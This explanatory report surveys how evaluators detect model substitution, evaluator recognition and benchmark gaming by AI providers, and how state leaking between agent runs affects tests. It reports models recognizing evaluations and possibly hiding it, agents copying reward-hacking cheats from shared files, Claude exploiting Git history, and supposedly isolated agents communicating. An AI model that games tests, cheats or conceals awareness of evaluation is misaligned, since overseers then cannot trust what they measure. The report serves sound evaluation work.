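where σₜ² is the variance of the surprisal. For an answer that the model did write, z should be close to a standard normal variable, which exceeds 3 about 0.135% of the time. An evaluator would then expect only 0.27 such answers in 200.

Honest services make substitution harder to detect because they use different temperatures, penalties for repeated words and hidden system prompts. These settings tend to shift all the answers together, whereas a substitute model adds a few odd ones. The method therefore finds the temperature that brings the sum of the z-scores closest to zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. To set a limit for this count, the evaluator runs the advertised model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and takes the highest of their 95th percentiles. In the experiments, the limit was 5 to 8 unusual answers out of 200.

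On 26 honest endpoints for two open models, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When a substitute model wrote a tenth of the answers, 200 requests were enough to detect it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Mei and colleagues adapted two-sample tests and calibrated them on the same range of honest configurations, but those tests detected none of the 10% substitutions they were tried on. The researchers created these mixtures themselves from real answers, so the detection rates may not hold for a company that chooses which requests to divert.

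The method had trouble detecting a substitute that was the previous release of the same model. With long answers from the developer's own platform, it detected this substitute at most 7% of the time, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers replaced. When the same release came from another host, the method detected it 69% of the time with only 200 requests and 10% of the answers replaced. An endpoint that openly added its own system prompt failed 79% of the tests with short answers and 99% of those with long ones. Mei and colleagues don't count this as substitution, but an evaluator who needs to know the full configuration would want the test to flag it.

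### The reference each test needs

The error rates in this table come from different models and experiments, so they don't rank the tests.

| Test | What the evaluator compares the answers with | False alarms | Missed substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | A database of answers from known models | 3% | 5% |
| Model Equality Testing | Answers to the same prompts from a trusted copy | 4.67% | 18.67% |
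| One-word answers, 40 prompts | One-word answers from a trusted deployment | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| API-TAIL, 200 requests, 10% substituted | The advertised model's weights | At most 6.9% | At most 31% in 13 of 16 settings |

Outside evaluators can't use API-TAIL on Claude or GPT models because they don't have the weights. The other tests need genuine answers from the claimed model. An evaluator checking a reseller can get these from the official API, but one who suspects the official API itself has no better reference to compare it with.

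An evaluator can compare a model's current answers with an earlier sample from the same API. This tests whether the answers have changed since the last evaluation, but it can't establish which system the provider ran on either day. The comparison needs a threshold based on normal variation across several days and times of day, or ordinary server changes will cause false alarms. False alarms also accumulate with regular checks. At a 5% false alarm rate per check, 52 independent weekly checks of an unchanged system have a 93% chance of producing at least one. An evaluator could use a stricter threshold, or repeat any failed check with new samples before discarding results.

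Ristea and Mavroudis warn that tests designed to tell one model from another may average out small changes within a single model. Asking a model for random numbers and colors may be enough to identify its weights, but it reveals little about a filter for dangerous biology. Safety evaluators should therefore add some of the actual test questions to the check and compare refusal rates.

### Providers that know the probes

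All of these tests assume that the service treats the test questions, or probes, like other requests. A provider that recognizes them can send them to the advertised model and everything else to a cheaper one. For every probe x,

P(y | x, service) = P(y | x, advertised model).

The evaluator then has exactly the data that an honest service would have produced, so no analysis of those answers can reveal the substitution. Sending the probes more often doesn't help. The trick would also take few resources, since an audit of 240 one-word answers is a tiny part of a large service's traffic.

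A provider could do something similar without a second model. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a concealed update, in which the provider changes the system and tunes the new version to match the old one on the probes it expects. They treat this as a possible threat and report no cases of it. Their evidence concerns routine changes, which the tests have a reasonable chance of detecting.

Evaluators can make probes harder to recognize. Bruckner proposes rewording the questions for each audit, since a request for a random color can be phrased in many ways. The idea is promising, but Bruckner has not yet tested whether rewording changes the answer distributions. API-TAIL can use ordinary user prompts, which are less conspicuous than repeated requests for a random number.

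Ristea and Mavroudis suggest splitting the probes into a public set, which lets others repeat the check, and a private set, which the evaluator replaces over time. Regular replacement matters because the provider can log any private probe it receives, and that probe is then no longer secret. If the private probes show a change but the public ones don't, the provider may have adapted to the public set.

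Keeping the wording of test questions private also doesn't help if the provider recognizes the evaluator's account, payment details or network address. Ristea and Mavroudis therefore recommend varying accounts, locations and usage patterns. For high-stakes audits, they also recommend remote attestation, in which hardware signs a statement of which software is running, because it doesn't depend on keeping the questions or the tester's identity secret.

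## Providers that can recognize the evaluator

Testers can vary their accounts and locations to defend against evaluator recognition, the provider's ability to tell a tester's requests from ordinary traffic. Recognition gives the provider a good estimate of e, the identity of the requester. This lets the provider treat testers differently from other customers, though recognition doesn't change any answers by itself.

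### Signals that identify a tester

| Signal | What can give a tester away | Does a fresh account remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Account | A work email domain, organization name or verified identity | Yes, if the new account has none of these |
| Payment | A card or billing address that other test accounts share | Only with separate payment details |
| Network address | Requests from an institute's own network | No |
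| Request metadata | Unusual client software or settings | No |
| Special endpoint | An address that only invited testers can use | Yes, but the tester loses the special access |
| Test questions | Wording from a known benchmark | No |
| Traffic pattern | Hundreds of similar prompts in a short time | No |

Several weak signals together can suggest that an account belongs to a tester. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to a tester, and testers are 500 times as likely as other customers to send a known benchmark question and 40 times as likely to send 100 near-identical prompts in an hour. If the two signals are independent, the odds that an account doing both belongs to a tester are about 500 × 40 / 10,000, or 2 to 1.

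Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the company linked accounts whose owners were trying to hide. Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude for training their own models. It connected the accounts through network addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, and traced some of them to specific researchers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed in unrelated customers' requests as cover.

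An evaluator that sends 100 prompts from each of five accounts would be much harder to notice than the campaigns Anthropic has reported, and Anthropic could report only the ones it caught. However, the warning signs it lists include heavy volume in a few areas and highly repetitive prompts, which are also features of a benchmark run. Anthropic is developing safeguards that would make Claude's answers less useful for training a rival model. If a classifier mistook an evaluator for a rival, the evaluator could be measuring a deliberately weakened system.

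### Special handling without deception

Providers often have good reasons to treat accounts differently. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program gives verified security professionals more permissive versions of its models, and OpenAI has published an example of the same request being treated differently with and without that status. An evaluator who passes the identity check is therefore testing a system that most customers don't have. OpenAI requires GPT-6 Cyber customers to register their network addresses before sending any requests, so anonymous testing isn't possible.

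In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI says that if an account's use looks risky, it may add monitoring, block more answers, withdraw advanced cyber capabilities or ban the account. It acknowledges that such enforcement is imprecise and can affect legitimate defenders.

Users may not know when their requests are rerouted to a different model. In the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a user quoted a notice in which OpenAI said it planned to notify people whom its cyber checks rerouted. Before those notifications arrived, an evaluator flagged by the checks could have tested the wrong model without any warning in the product.

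Special access can also go wrong by accident. The UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours of expert work. This single attack pattern worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final setup because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI reported this in the system card.

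None of these cases is deceptive. A rule that restricts every account with the same record can distort a test, but the provider didn't adopt it for that purpose. A provider is deceptive when it changes its answers because it is being tested and lets people believe the results show what customers get. The measured rate is wrong in either case, so an evaluator should look for a difference in treatment before trying to establish why it exists.

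### Searches in Meta's ad library

Jeff Horwitz reported for Reuters on December 31, 2025, that Meta had prepared for a regulator's test of how it handled scam advertising in Japan. The article is collected in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. In 2024 Meta feared that Japan would force it to verify every advertiser's identity. It also realized that Japanese regulators were using its Ad Library, a public database where anyone can search Facebook and Instagram ads by keyword, as a simple test of how well it dealt with scams.

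According to internal documents, Meta staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users of the library most often searched for to find scam ads. They repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted fraudulent-looking ads from both the library and Meta's platforms. Staff wrote that they wanted such ads to be "not findable" by outsiders such as regulators and journalists. After a few months, they were finding fewer than 100 a week, and none in the last four days of the effort. Japan did not impose the verification rule, and Meta added the method to a playbook for other markets, including the United States, Europe and India.

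Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, said that removing scam ads from the library was not misleading, because Meta was also removing them from its systems overall. He added that fewer scam ads in the library meant fewer on the platform.

Stone is right that the deleted ads disappeared for everyone. Horwitz doesn't describe a separate set of results for regulators, and Meta didn't need to identify any regulator's account, because the popular search terms were enough. But the searches were no longer a fair sample. If they reached 5% of all scam ads, deleting everything they found would cut the number of scam ads by 5%, while a regulator who repeated the searches would see a fall of 100%. The true share is unknown, so the size of the distortion is also unknown.

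An AI provider could do the same with a published safety benchmark by training its model to refuse those exact prompts. Every customer would get the same answers, so the clean-slate condition would hold, but the score would no longer predict how the model handles similar requests. Regulators in Japan could have checked for this by searching for new terms after the cleanup, and evaluators can check a language model by testing it with newly written prompts.

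### The Llama 4 model on LMArena

A provider does not need to recognize the evaluator if it supplies the system being tested. On the LMArena leaderboard, also known as Chatbot Arena, members of the public compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, its announcement, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, credited "an experimental chat version" with a score of 1417 on LMArena. The model that people could download was a different version.

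In a statement of April 8, reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena wrote that Meta's interpretation of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to please human voters. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons, promised to add the public version of the model and changed its rules. *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that the experimental model's answers in this data were longer and more heavily formatted, with many emoticons. The public version came 32nd. AINews reported that it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

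Meta replied that it experiments with many variants and had optimized this one for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customized models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the name. But there was no notice that the results did not apply to the freely available model.

A careful reader could have noticed that the version was unusual, so this is a weaker case of deception than a secret switch. Still, the ranking would have misled most people who wanted to know how good the downloadable model was.

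Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that LMArena let a few providers test many variants privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average. The researchers also point out that nothing guaranteed that the version on the leaderboard matched the one in the public API. Several of them work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, as the paper discloses. They recommend that LMArena publish every score and limit private testing, for example to three variants at a time.

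LMArena could test the standard Maverick because Meta had published its weights. With a closed model, an evaluator would have to buy access to the public API through an ordinary account and repeat the test there.

### How few answers a provider has to change

A provider that knows the test questions can also alter individual answers. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for models that give yes-or-no answers, such as whether to approve a loan. According to the paper, auditors currently have to notify companies before an audit, which gives a company time to prepare different answers for the auditor.

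An auditor can look for signs of tampering by comparing the provider's answers with independent reference data. If the provider knows which sets of answers the auditor would accept as honest, it can choose one that also passes the fairness test. The auditor therefore has to keep the reference data secret.

Secrecy helps only to a degree. Let δ be the distance between the reference answers and the nearest set of answers that would pass, and let τ be the disagreement the auditor tolerates. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues assume that every honest model within this tolerance is equally likely. Under that assumption, the chance of catching a provider that changes its answers just enough to pass rises from zero when δ is zero to near certainty as δ approaches τ.

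Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate how many answers the provider has to change. They measure unfairness as the gap between the approval rates of two groups, d = p₁ − p₀, and the provider passes if the gap is no larger than a limit ε. Changing one answer in a group of n people moves that group's rate by 1/n. One change can therefore reduce the gap by at most 1/n_min, where n_min is the size of the smaller group, and the number of changes m must satisfy

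m ≥ (d − ε) × n_min.

Suppose the auditor sends 400 queries, 200 for each group, and allows a gap of 0.10. The model approves 120 people in one group (60%) and 98 in the other (49%), so the gap is 0.11 and the model would fail. The provider has to hide a disparity of 0.01, which takes 0.01 × 200 = 2 changes. If it rejects two more people in the favored group, that group's approval rate falls to 59% and the model passes.

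To catch such changes, the auditor can include k canaries, queries for which it already knows the model's true answer. If the provider changes m of n answers, each canary has a probability of m/n of being among them. Let q be the probability that the provider fails to recognize a canary and leave it alone. The chance of catching at least one change is then

1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ.

With two changes in 400 answers, 20 canaries and q = 1, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%. The formula is approximate because it treats the canaries as independent draws. By an exact calculation, the auditor would need to know the true answers to 274 of the 400 queries to have a 90% chance of detection, which would leave only 126 to audit.

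Godinot and colleagues suggest crowdsourcing those true answers or collecting them from the provider's public API. Answers from the public API are a better standard because they reflect what customers get. Crowdsourced answers show what is correct, and a model that hasn't been tampered with can still get them wrong. One of the paper's own models was about 82% accurate, and such a model would disagree with at least one of 20 correct answers 98% of the time.

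### An audit that hides which answers count

The protocol proposed by Godinot and colleagues makes the provider answer many more questions than the auditor will read. It has five steps:

1. The provider and the auditor agree on a large set of candidate queries.
2. The provider answers all of them and stores the answers in a database.
3. The provider sends the auditor a cryptographic digest of the database, a short code that commits it to those answers without revealing them.
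4. The auditor picks a random sample, adds some canaries, and fetches only those answers. The method of fetching keeps the provider from learning which ones they are.
5. The auditor verifies that the answers came from the committed database, checks the canaries and calculates the gap.

The fourth step uses private information retrieval. Suppose the database holds the four answers 1, 0, 0 and 1, and the auditor wants the third. The auditor writes the selection as 0, 0, 1, 0 and encrypts each number. The encryption scheme allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, so the provider can multiply each answer by its selection number and add the results without reading the selection. The sum is 1×0 + 0×0 + 0×1 + 1×0 = 0, the third answer. The provider returns the sum in encrypted form, and only the auditor can decrypt it.

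The real scheme arranges the answers in a table to save work. One retrieval took about 28 milliseconds from a 128-mebibyte database, which can hold about a billion yes-or-no answers, and 3.6 seconds from an 8-gibibyte database. These times exclude setting up the system and producing the answers.

Because the provider doesn't know which answers the auditor will read, it has to reduce the gap across all the candidates, with some margin for an unlucky sample. Godinot and colleagues prove that it can pass with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ is now the risk of failing, by changing

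(d − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min)) × N_min

answers, where N_min is the size of the smaller group among the candidates. Take 2,000 balanced candidates, a sample of 400 and a 95% chance of passing. The square root comes to about 0.209, and hiding a disparity of 0.01 takes 220 changes instead of two. That is 11% of the answers, and 20 canaries would catch it 90% of the time.

This comparison makes the protocol look stronger than it is, because the formula gives a number of changes that guarantees a pass, and fewer may be enough. The margin of 0.209 is also larger than many realistic limits. If the limit is 0.05 and the true gap is 0.06, removing the gap entirely takes 60 changes, which 20 canaries would catch 46% of the time. A provider willing to accept roughly even odds of passing could make just 10 changes and bring the gap down to the limit. Ten in 2,000 is the same share as two in 400, so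 the canaries would again catch it 9.5% of the time. The clear benefit of hiding the sample is that a cheating provider can no longer be sure of passing.

Godinot and colleagues tested the idea on three public datasets, covering credit card defaults, predictions of reoffending (COMPAS) and hate speech (HateDay). In each case, a simulated provider tried to hide half its gap. The table gives the chance of detection with 50 canaries in three of the seven settings.

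| Dataset and groups | Original gap | Ordinary audit | Hidden sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 16.4 points | 67.9% | 90.0% |
| Credit cards, gender | 2.8 points | 20.2% | 36.4% |
| HateDay, language | 0.8 points | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The researchers calculated these chances with the canary formula, so no experiment involved a provider that adapted its strategy. Much of the improvement also depends on the assumption that the provider would remove its whole gap instead of half, because the required margin was larger than the allowed gap in all seven settings. The simulated provider therefore changed about twice the share of answers, which roughly doubles a low detection rate. A provider that removed only half despite the risk would have been about as likely to be detected as in an ordinary audit.

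Under the protocol, the provider also knows all the candidates and that they belong to an audit, so it could run them all through a more cautious system. Only the canaries could reveal this, and they are hard to keep secret. If the auditor collects the true answers from the public API beforehand, the provider can search its logs for candidates that someone has already asked. If the auditor collects them afterward, the provider can recognize the candidates and repeat its altered answers. Choosing candidates that ordinary customers often ask would make the log search much less useful.

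Godinot and colleagues built the protocol for yes-or-no classifiers and expect it to extend to other measures if there is a known limit on how much one changed answer can affect them. The protocol is harder to apply to free text. Private retrieval can return a paragraph as well as a single digit, so an evaluator might adapt the protocol to one-question refusal tests and grade the retrieved answers. But a language model can give different answers to the same prompt even when the provider is honest, so one mismatched canary would prove little. The protocol suits tests of agents even less, because each step depends on the one before and the evaluator can't list all the queries in advance.

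### Covert and declared testing

An evaluator can also test through ordinary accounts without telling the provider. In November 2025, Horwitz tested Meta's advertising rules, giving resellers a real name but not telling Meta. The ads promised an implausible return of 10% a week and appeared in the feeds of more than 20,000 users. They ran through resellers' accounts, which had special protection from Meta's automatic enforcement. In an early trial without such an account, Meta's systems immediately shut down flagged ads. A tester with only an ordinary account might have concluded that the rules worked.

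Covert testing gives the best evidence of what customers get, but it has serious drawbacks for AI safety work. Dangerous prompts can lead the provider to restrict the account. Under OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, testers can restore access by verifying their identity, but then they are no longer anonymous. Covert testers also can't examine unreleased models or read the raw reasoning traces that OpenAI has made available to the outside evaluators METR and Apollo Research since GPT-5. Testers who open many accounts may break the provider's terms and need legal protection.

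Declared testing offers deeper access but gives the provider time to prepare. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) shows how a platform that recommends posts can do this. Suppose an automated detector scores each post from 0 to 1 for harm, and the regulator limits the average score of the posts users see to 0.20. The platform can replace a harmful post with a paraphrase that the detector scores at 0.10, which lowers the average without reducing the harm.

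The researchers propose grouping posts with the same meaning and giving each post the highest score in its group. If every harmful group contains a post that scores at least 0.85, an average score of 0.20 means that at most 0.20 / 0.85, or 23.5%, of what users see is harmful. If each post keeps its own score and harmful posts can score as low as 0.10, the limit is 200%, which rules nothing out. The guarantee depends on the auditor grouping the posts correctly, and the researchers tested it only on synthetic data. An evaluator who measures refusals could similarly report the worst result among several wordings of each request.

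For most evaluations, the best approach is to declare the main test and run part of it covertly. The evaluator randomly divides a pool of new questions in two and, over the same days, sends one half through the declared route and the other through ordinary accounts. The halves should be about equally difficult, and the provider can't learn the wording of one from its logs of the other. If the true failure rates are 7% through the declared route and 14% through ordinary accounts, about 300 answers from each would detect the difference 80% of the time at the 5% significance level.

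A difference in rates between the evaluator's account and ordinary accounts wouldn't prove deception, because a missing filter or a special access program could also cause it. Before publishing, the evaluator should ask the provider to explain the difference. Matching rates are reassuring only if the provider did not recognize the ordinary accounts, so a few unlinked accounts are better than one account with heavy traffic.

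### Models that recognize the test

Even if the provider cannot identify the requester, the model may detect from the prompt that it is being tested. OpenAI calls this evaluation awareness and notes that a model may change its behavior as a result. A fresh account does not prevent this, because the clue is in the prompt x, not in the requester's history or identity. A model can therefore behave better on test prompts than on the real requests they are meant to represent, even when the clean-slate condition holds.

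Apollo Research tested a near-final version of GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, which means deliberately scoring below one's ability. It gave the model a reason to score below 50% by telling it that a high score might lead OpenAI to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. According to the system card, GPT-5.5 still answered 99.6% of the questions correctly. But in 52% of these samples, its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with 0% when it had no incentive to do badly. In some samples, GPT-5.5 named a "sandbagging/deception eval".

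The 0% suggests that the added story about consequences, rather than the questions themselves, revealed that it was a test. It's therefore unclear whether GPT-5.5 would also do its best in a situation it believed was real.

The suspicion that GPT-5.5 expressed in its reasoning can't account for its good result. Only 0.4% of its answers were wrong, and 48% of the samples showed no clear sign of suspicion. Even if every wrong answer came from those samples, the model would have been right in 99.2% of them. Suspicion that it left out of its reasoning could still account for the result.

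Written signs of evaluation awareness are becoming more common in OpenAI's models. In Apollo's tests, they appeared in 22.1% of samples from GPT-5.5, compared with 17.3% for GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for GPT-5.3 Codex. Ivanov notes in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* that Apollo also gave evaluation awareness as a reason it could not properly assess Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

A fall in these rates could mean that models are concealing their awareness better, as Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to do. Visible reasoning can also be hard to interpret. In one training experiment, OpenAI struggled to tell whether a model thought it was being evaluated because its reasoning about tests and rewards was so elaborate. Models can also misjudge an evaluation's purpose. Forkast describes a later Apollo test in which a model did so in about 70% of the samples where it tried to game the evaluation.

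More realistic prompts can remove some of the clues, and an evaluator can compare versions of a test with and without a suspicious detail. Neither method reveals what a model has noticed but not written down. METR (2026) observed substantial reasoning about the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol. It warns that if later models show far fewer bad tendencies, they may simply have learned to evade detection. METR says ruling this out requires deep access to the provider's internal systems, which an evaluator can't get anonymously.

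## Traces that test runs leave for later runs

An agent can also find clues that earlier test runs left behind, even if the model has no memory of those runs. Agents edit files, fill in forms and send searches, and later agents may read the traces of these actions. If an agent saves its solution in a shared folder, every later agent that opens the folder has information that the first agent did not start with.

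In the clean-slate condition, such a trace is part of the history h. It may be on the evaluator's computer or someone else's website, so the condition can fail even if the provider keeps every promise about account memory and caches.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the Git history of previous trials. Shared state can also lower scores, for example when leftover processes use up a machine's memory and several runs fail together.

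Clearing up after each run is hard because a tool call can take effect after the agent has stopped. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026) demonstrated this in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, using scripted tool calls instead of a model. Run A sent a local service a request to change a stored value. The service acknowledged the request and made the change 0, 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds later. Run B then began with fresh task files and set the value it needed. In all 150 pairs with a delay, A's change arrived after B's setup and altered B's score. In the 50 pairs without a delay, B's setup overwrote A's change, so B's score was unaffected.

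Storing each run's data under a separate key reduced the number of altered scores from 150 to zero in 200 pairs. So did waiting until A's change had finished, then restoring the starting value and checking it before B began. Casheekar and Tangirala built the fault into the system on purpose, so these counts do not measure how often it happens in real evaluations.

A review of the public documentation for ten agent benchmarks found that eight explicitly described how they reset state or deliberately kept it. Six did not specify what happens to unfinished operations, and only three gave explicit evidence of counting runs separately. A single reviewer coded the documentation, and the benchmarks may have safeguards that it leaves out.

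Runs that aren't independent can make an agent look more reliable than it is. Some benchmarks report the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts. If an agent has a 75% success rate, three independent attempts will all succeed about 42% of the time. If the agent can copy a successful first attempt in the second and third, that figure could approach 75%.

### Search queries that became web pages

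BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that some shopping sites had automatically turned search queries from agents working on these questions into lasting public pages, which search engines can index. A later agent working on the same question is likely to search for similar phrases, so it may well find the page.

One agent worked out that several AI agents had already searched for the same puzzle and that the shopping pages were not real matches.

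Such a page contains an earlier agent's query, not an answer. It could still help a later agent by showing how the earlier one broke the question into parts, or mislead it by repeating a wrong guess. The later agent could also learn from the page that the question comes from a test, and rewording the prompt would not prevent this form of evaluation awareness.

Anthropic's published figures include no separate count of the shopping pages or estimate of their effect on scores. The company did correct its BrowseComp scores in March, after an improved detection system flagged more answers that agents had reached in ways the benchmark's designers did not intend. The figures for Opus come from Anthropic's Opus *System Card* (2026), and those for Sonnet from the equivalent document.

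| Model and setup | Newly flagged answers | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, one agent | 3 | 83.97% | 83.73% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, several agents | 11 | 86.81% | 86.57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, one agent | 9 | 74.72% | 74.01% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, several agents | 11 | 82.62% | 82.07% |

For the single-agent scores, Anthropic marked the flagged answers wrong. For the other scores, it blocked the leaks and ran the questions again. Opus got 8 of the 11 right and Sonnet got 5. Rerunning is fairer, because an agent that took a shortcut might have been able to find the answer properly.

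These corrections cover unintended solutions of every kind, so they do not measure the effect of the shopping pages. They also do not set an upper limit on it, because the detection system would have had little reason to flag an agent that saw an old query, skipped a dead end and then found the answer by legitimate research. The effect on scores was probably small, since the pages held only queries, but it has not been measured. Ordinary reruns would not reveal an effect of a few tenths of a point, because the standard error of an 84% score on 1,266 questions is about 1 point.

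The problem could grow because each new run can add pages. If an evaluator tests five models one after another, the fifth may encounter more traces than the first. Alternating between the models would spread the exposure more evenly but would not remove the pages, which are on someone else's website. Even looking for traces is risky, because typing a test question into a shop's search box could create a new page.

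### Why contact between agents ruins independence

The shopping pages arose by accident, but agents have also left messages for one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated during an evaluation. *Incident Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test at the institute in which one agent left public notes that later runs found and used.

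*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured how much such contact can change behavior. Its 17 experiments used programming problems from ImpossibleBench, in which one test expects a wrong answer, so an agent can pass only by cheating. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

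Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that listed each teammate's code from the previous round and labeled it accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Suppose an evaluator tests ten agents in turn and forgets to empty the folder between runs. Each agent has a 7% chance of cheating until the first one does, and a 94% chance after that. The chance that no agent cheats is 48% (0.93¹⁰). If at least one does, about six of the ten cheat on average. The evaluator will therefore usually measure either 0% or a rate far above the 7% expected if the folder were emptied between runs. The bias grows with the number of runs, and with 100 agents the expected rate is 82%.

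The gap between 4% and 94% probably overstates the effect of seeing a cheat. Agents in that experiment saw whatever their live teammates had done on the same problem, and if a problem made cheating tempting, agents would both leave more cheats in the file and cheat more afterward. The team instructions also said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. That sentence had a large effect by itself, as 30 of 68 lone agents who received it cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty file and no such sentence.

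In other experiments, Vaid avoided these problems by planting the file and changing one feature at a time. The table shows the share of agents that cheated.

| Model | No accepted cheat in the file | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

By this measure, one accepted cheat raised the rate by 41 to 77 percentage points. That is less than the 90-point gap in the live teams but still enough to ruin a test.

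A trace labeled as bad can still lead later agents to cheat. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too. An evaluator who finds a leftover cheat should therefore delete it instead of adding a warning, although Vaid has not tested whether deletion stops the spread.

The effect varied by task and by the kind of contact. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest, but no agents cheated on a second problem. Among new agents that received only the written notes of an agent that had seen an accepted cheat, 39% cheated, compared with 32% in the comparison group. These notes influenced agents much less than the maintenance notes that Liang and colleagues studied.

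Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. A leak of this kind could therefore change a ranking by raising some models' cheating rates but not others'. Predicting which models are vulnerable is hard. Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

Vaid's agents also had a file meant to be read, while agents may not notice an accidental trace. If agents find an accepted cheat in a share f of later runs, the expected rate using the figures above is 7% + f × 87%. With f at 5%, the measured rate would rise from 7% to about 11%.

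### A two-session test for managed agents

An evaluator who rents a hosted agent cannot inspect the provider's machines, but can test whether information from one session appears in the next. LatticeFlow AI's *Session Isolation (Claude Managed Agent)* describes a simple version of such a test for agents on Anthropic's Managed Agents service. These agents consist of a session log, a program that calls Claude and carries out its tool requests, and a sandbox where Claude can run code and edit files.

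The test has two parts:

1. **Memory.** The evaluator tells the agent a newly generated secret in session A, then asks in session B whether it knows the secret. A second model checks the reply for any sign of it, including a paraphrase.
2. **Files.** The evaluator asks the agent in session A to write a unique string to a known file path, and confirms from the tool's output that the write succeeded. In session B, the evaluator asks the agent to read that path. The test fails if any successful tool result contains the string.

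A failure is strong evidence of a leak. If the secret has 12 random hexadecimal characters, the chance of guessing it is about 1 in 280 trillion, so this test avoids the problem of lucky guesses in the FORGETMENOT audit. The file test also checks the tool results directly, so it does not depend on the agent's account of what it found.

A pass shows much less, only that the agent did not reveal one secret or retrieve one file on one occasion. Under the stated scoring rule, the file test would count as passed even if the agent in session B never tried to open the file. LatticeFlow AI's example of a pass does include an attempted read that returned "No such file or directory". Evaluators should require such an attempt and treat a session without one as inconclusive.

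The memory test relies on a direct question, which can miss stored information, as the account memory audit found. The file test covers only one path, so information could still pass between sessions through a Git history, database or package cache elsewhere, or through a public web page.

Running two consecutive sessions of one customer's agent doesn't test for leaks between customers or between simultaneous sessions. If sessions only occasionally land on the same uncleaned machine, a single pair will usually miss the fault, so the evaluator has to repeat the test.

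LatticeFlow AI has companion checks for some of these gaps. *Egress Control (Claude Managed Agent)* scores whether the network settings restrict the agent's outbound connections. *Audit Log Integrity (Claude Managed Agent)* checks whether the session history records every category of activity and whether anyone can alter individual entries. Even with restricted network settings, an agent may still be able to leave information on a site that the settings allow.

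### Remedies and their costs

The most reliable way to remove leftover files is to create a new sandbox for every run and destroy it afterward. In *MacAgentBench* (2026), a virtual machine starts from a clean shared image and is ready within 30 seconds. That delay is manageable for 100 runs, which would need up to 50 minutes of startup time in total and much less waiting if run in parallel. *ParanoiaEval* (2026) used a fresh container for each of 9,600 runs and a separate configuration directory so that no conversation or cached context carried over. At 30 seconds each, that many startups would take 80 machine-hours.

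Rebuilding large software projects can take far more resources, so evaluators may want to reuse parts of a sandbox. *DDBench* (2026), a test of debugging skills, discards the agent's container and restores the source code but keeps the source volume and a tool cache, so the next run has less to rebuild. The Git commands it uses to restore the code do not by themselves erase old commits or ignored files. Unless something else removes these, a later agent could find an earlier agent's work, much as Claude did in Anthropic's internal tests. The benchmark also has a command for a full reset, which is safer when the result matters.

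New sandboxes need equal resources as well as empty disks. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks, differed by 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and least resources. To check whether earlier runs still affect later ones, an evaluator can run the same tasks in a different order. *AlphaDiana* (2026) warns that results may depend on task order if a later task inherits hidden state from an earlier one.

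A new sandbox does not remove traces that earlier runs left on public web pages. Using recorded or offline web content avoids this problem, because every agent searches the same fixed collection and cannot add to it. The evaluator also has to turn off the provider's own web search, which may run outside the sandbox. *DRBench Pro* (2026) does both in one of its settings, where research agents search a July 2026 copy of English Wikipedia.

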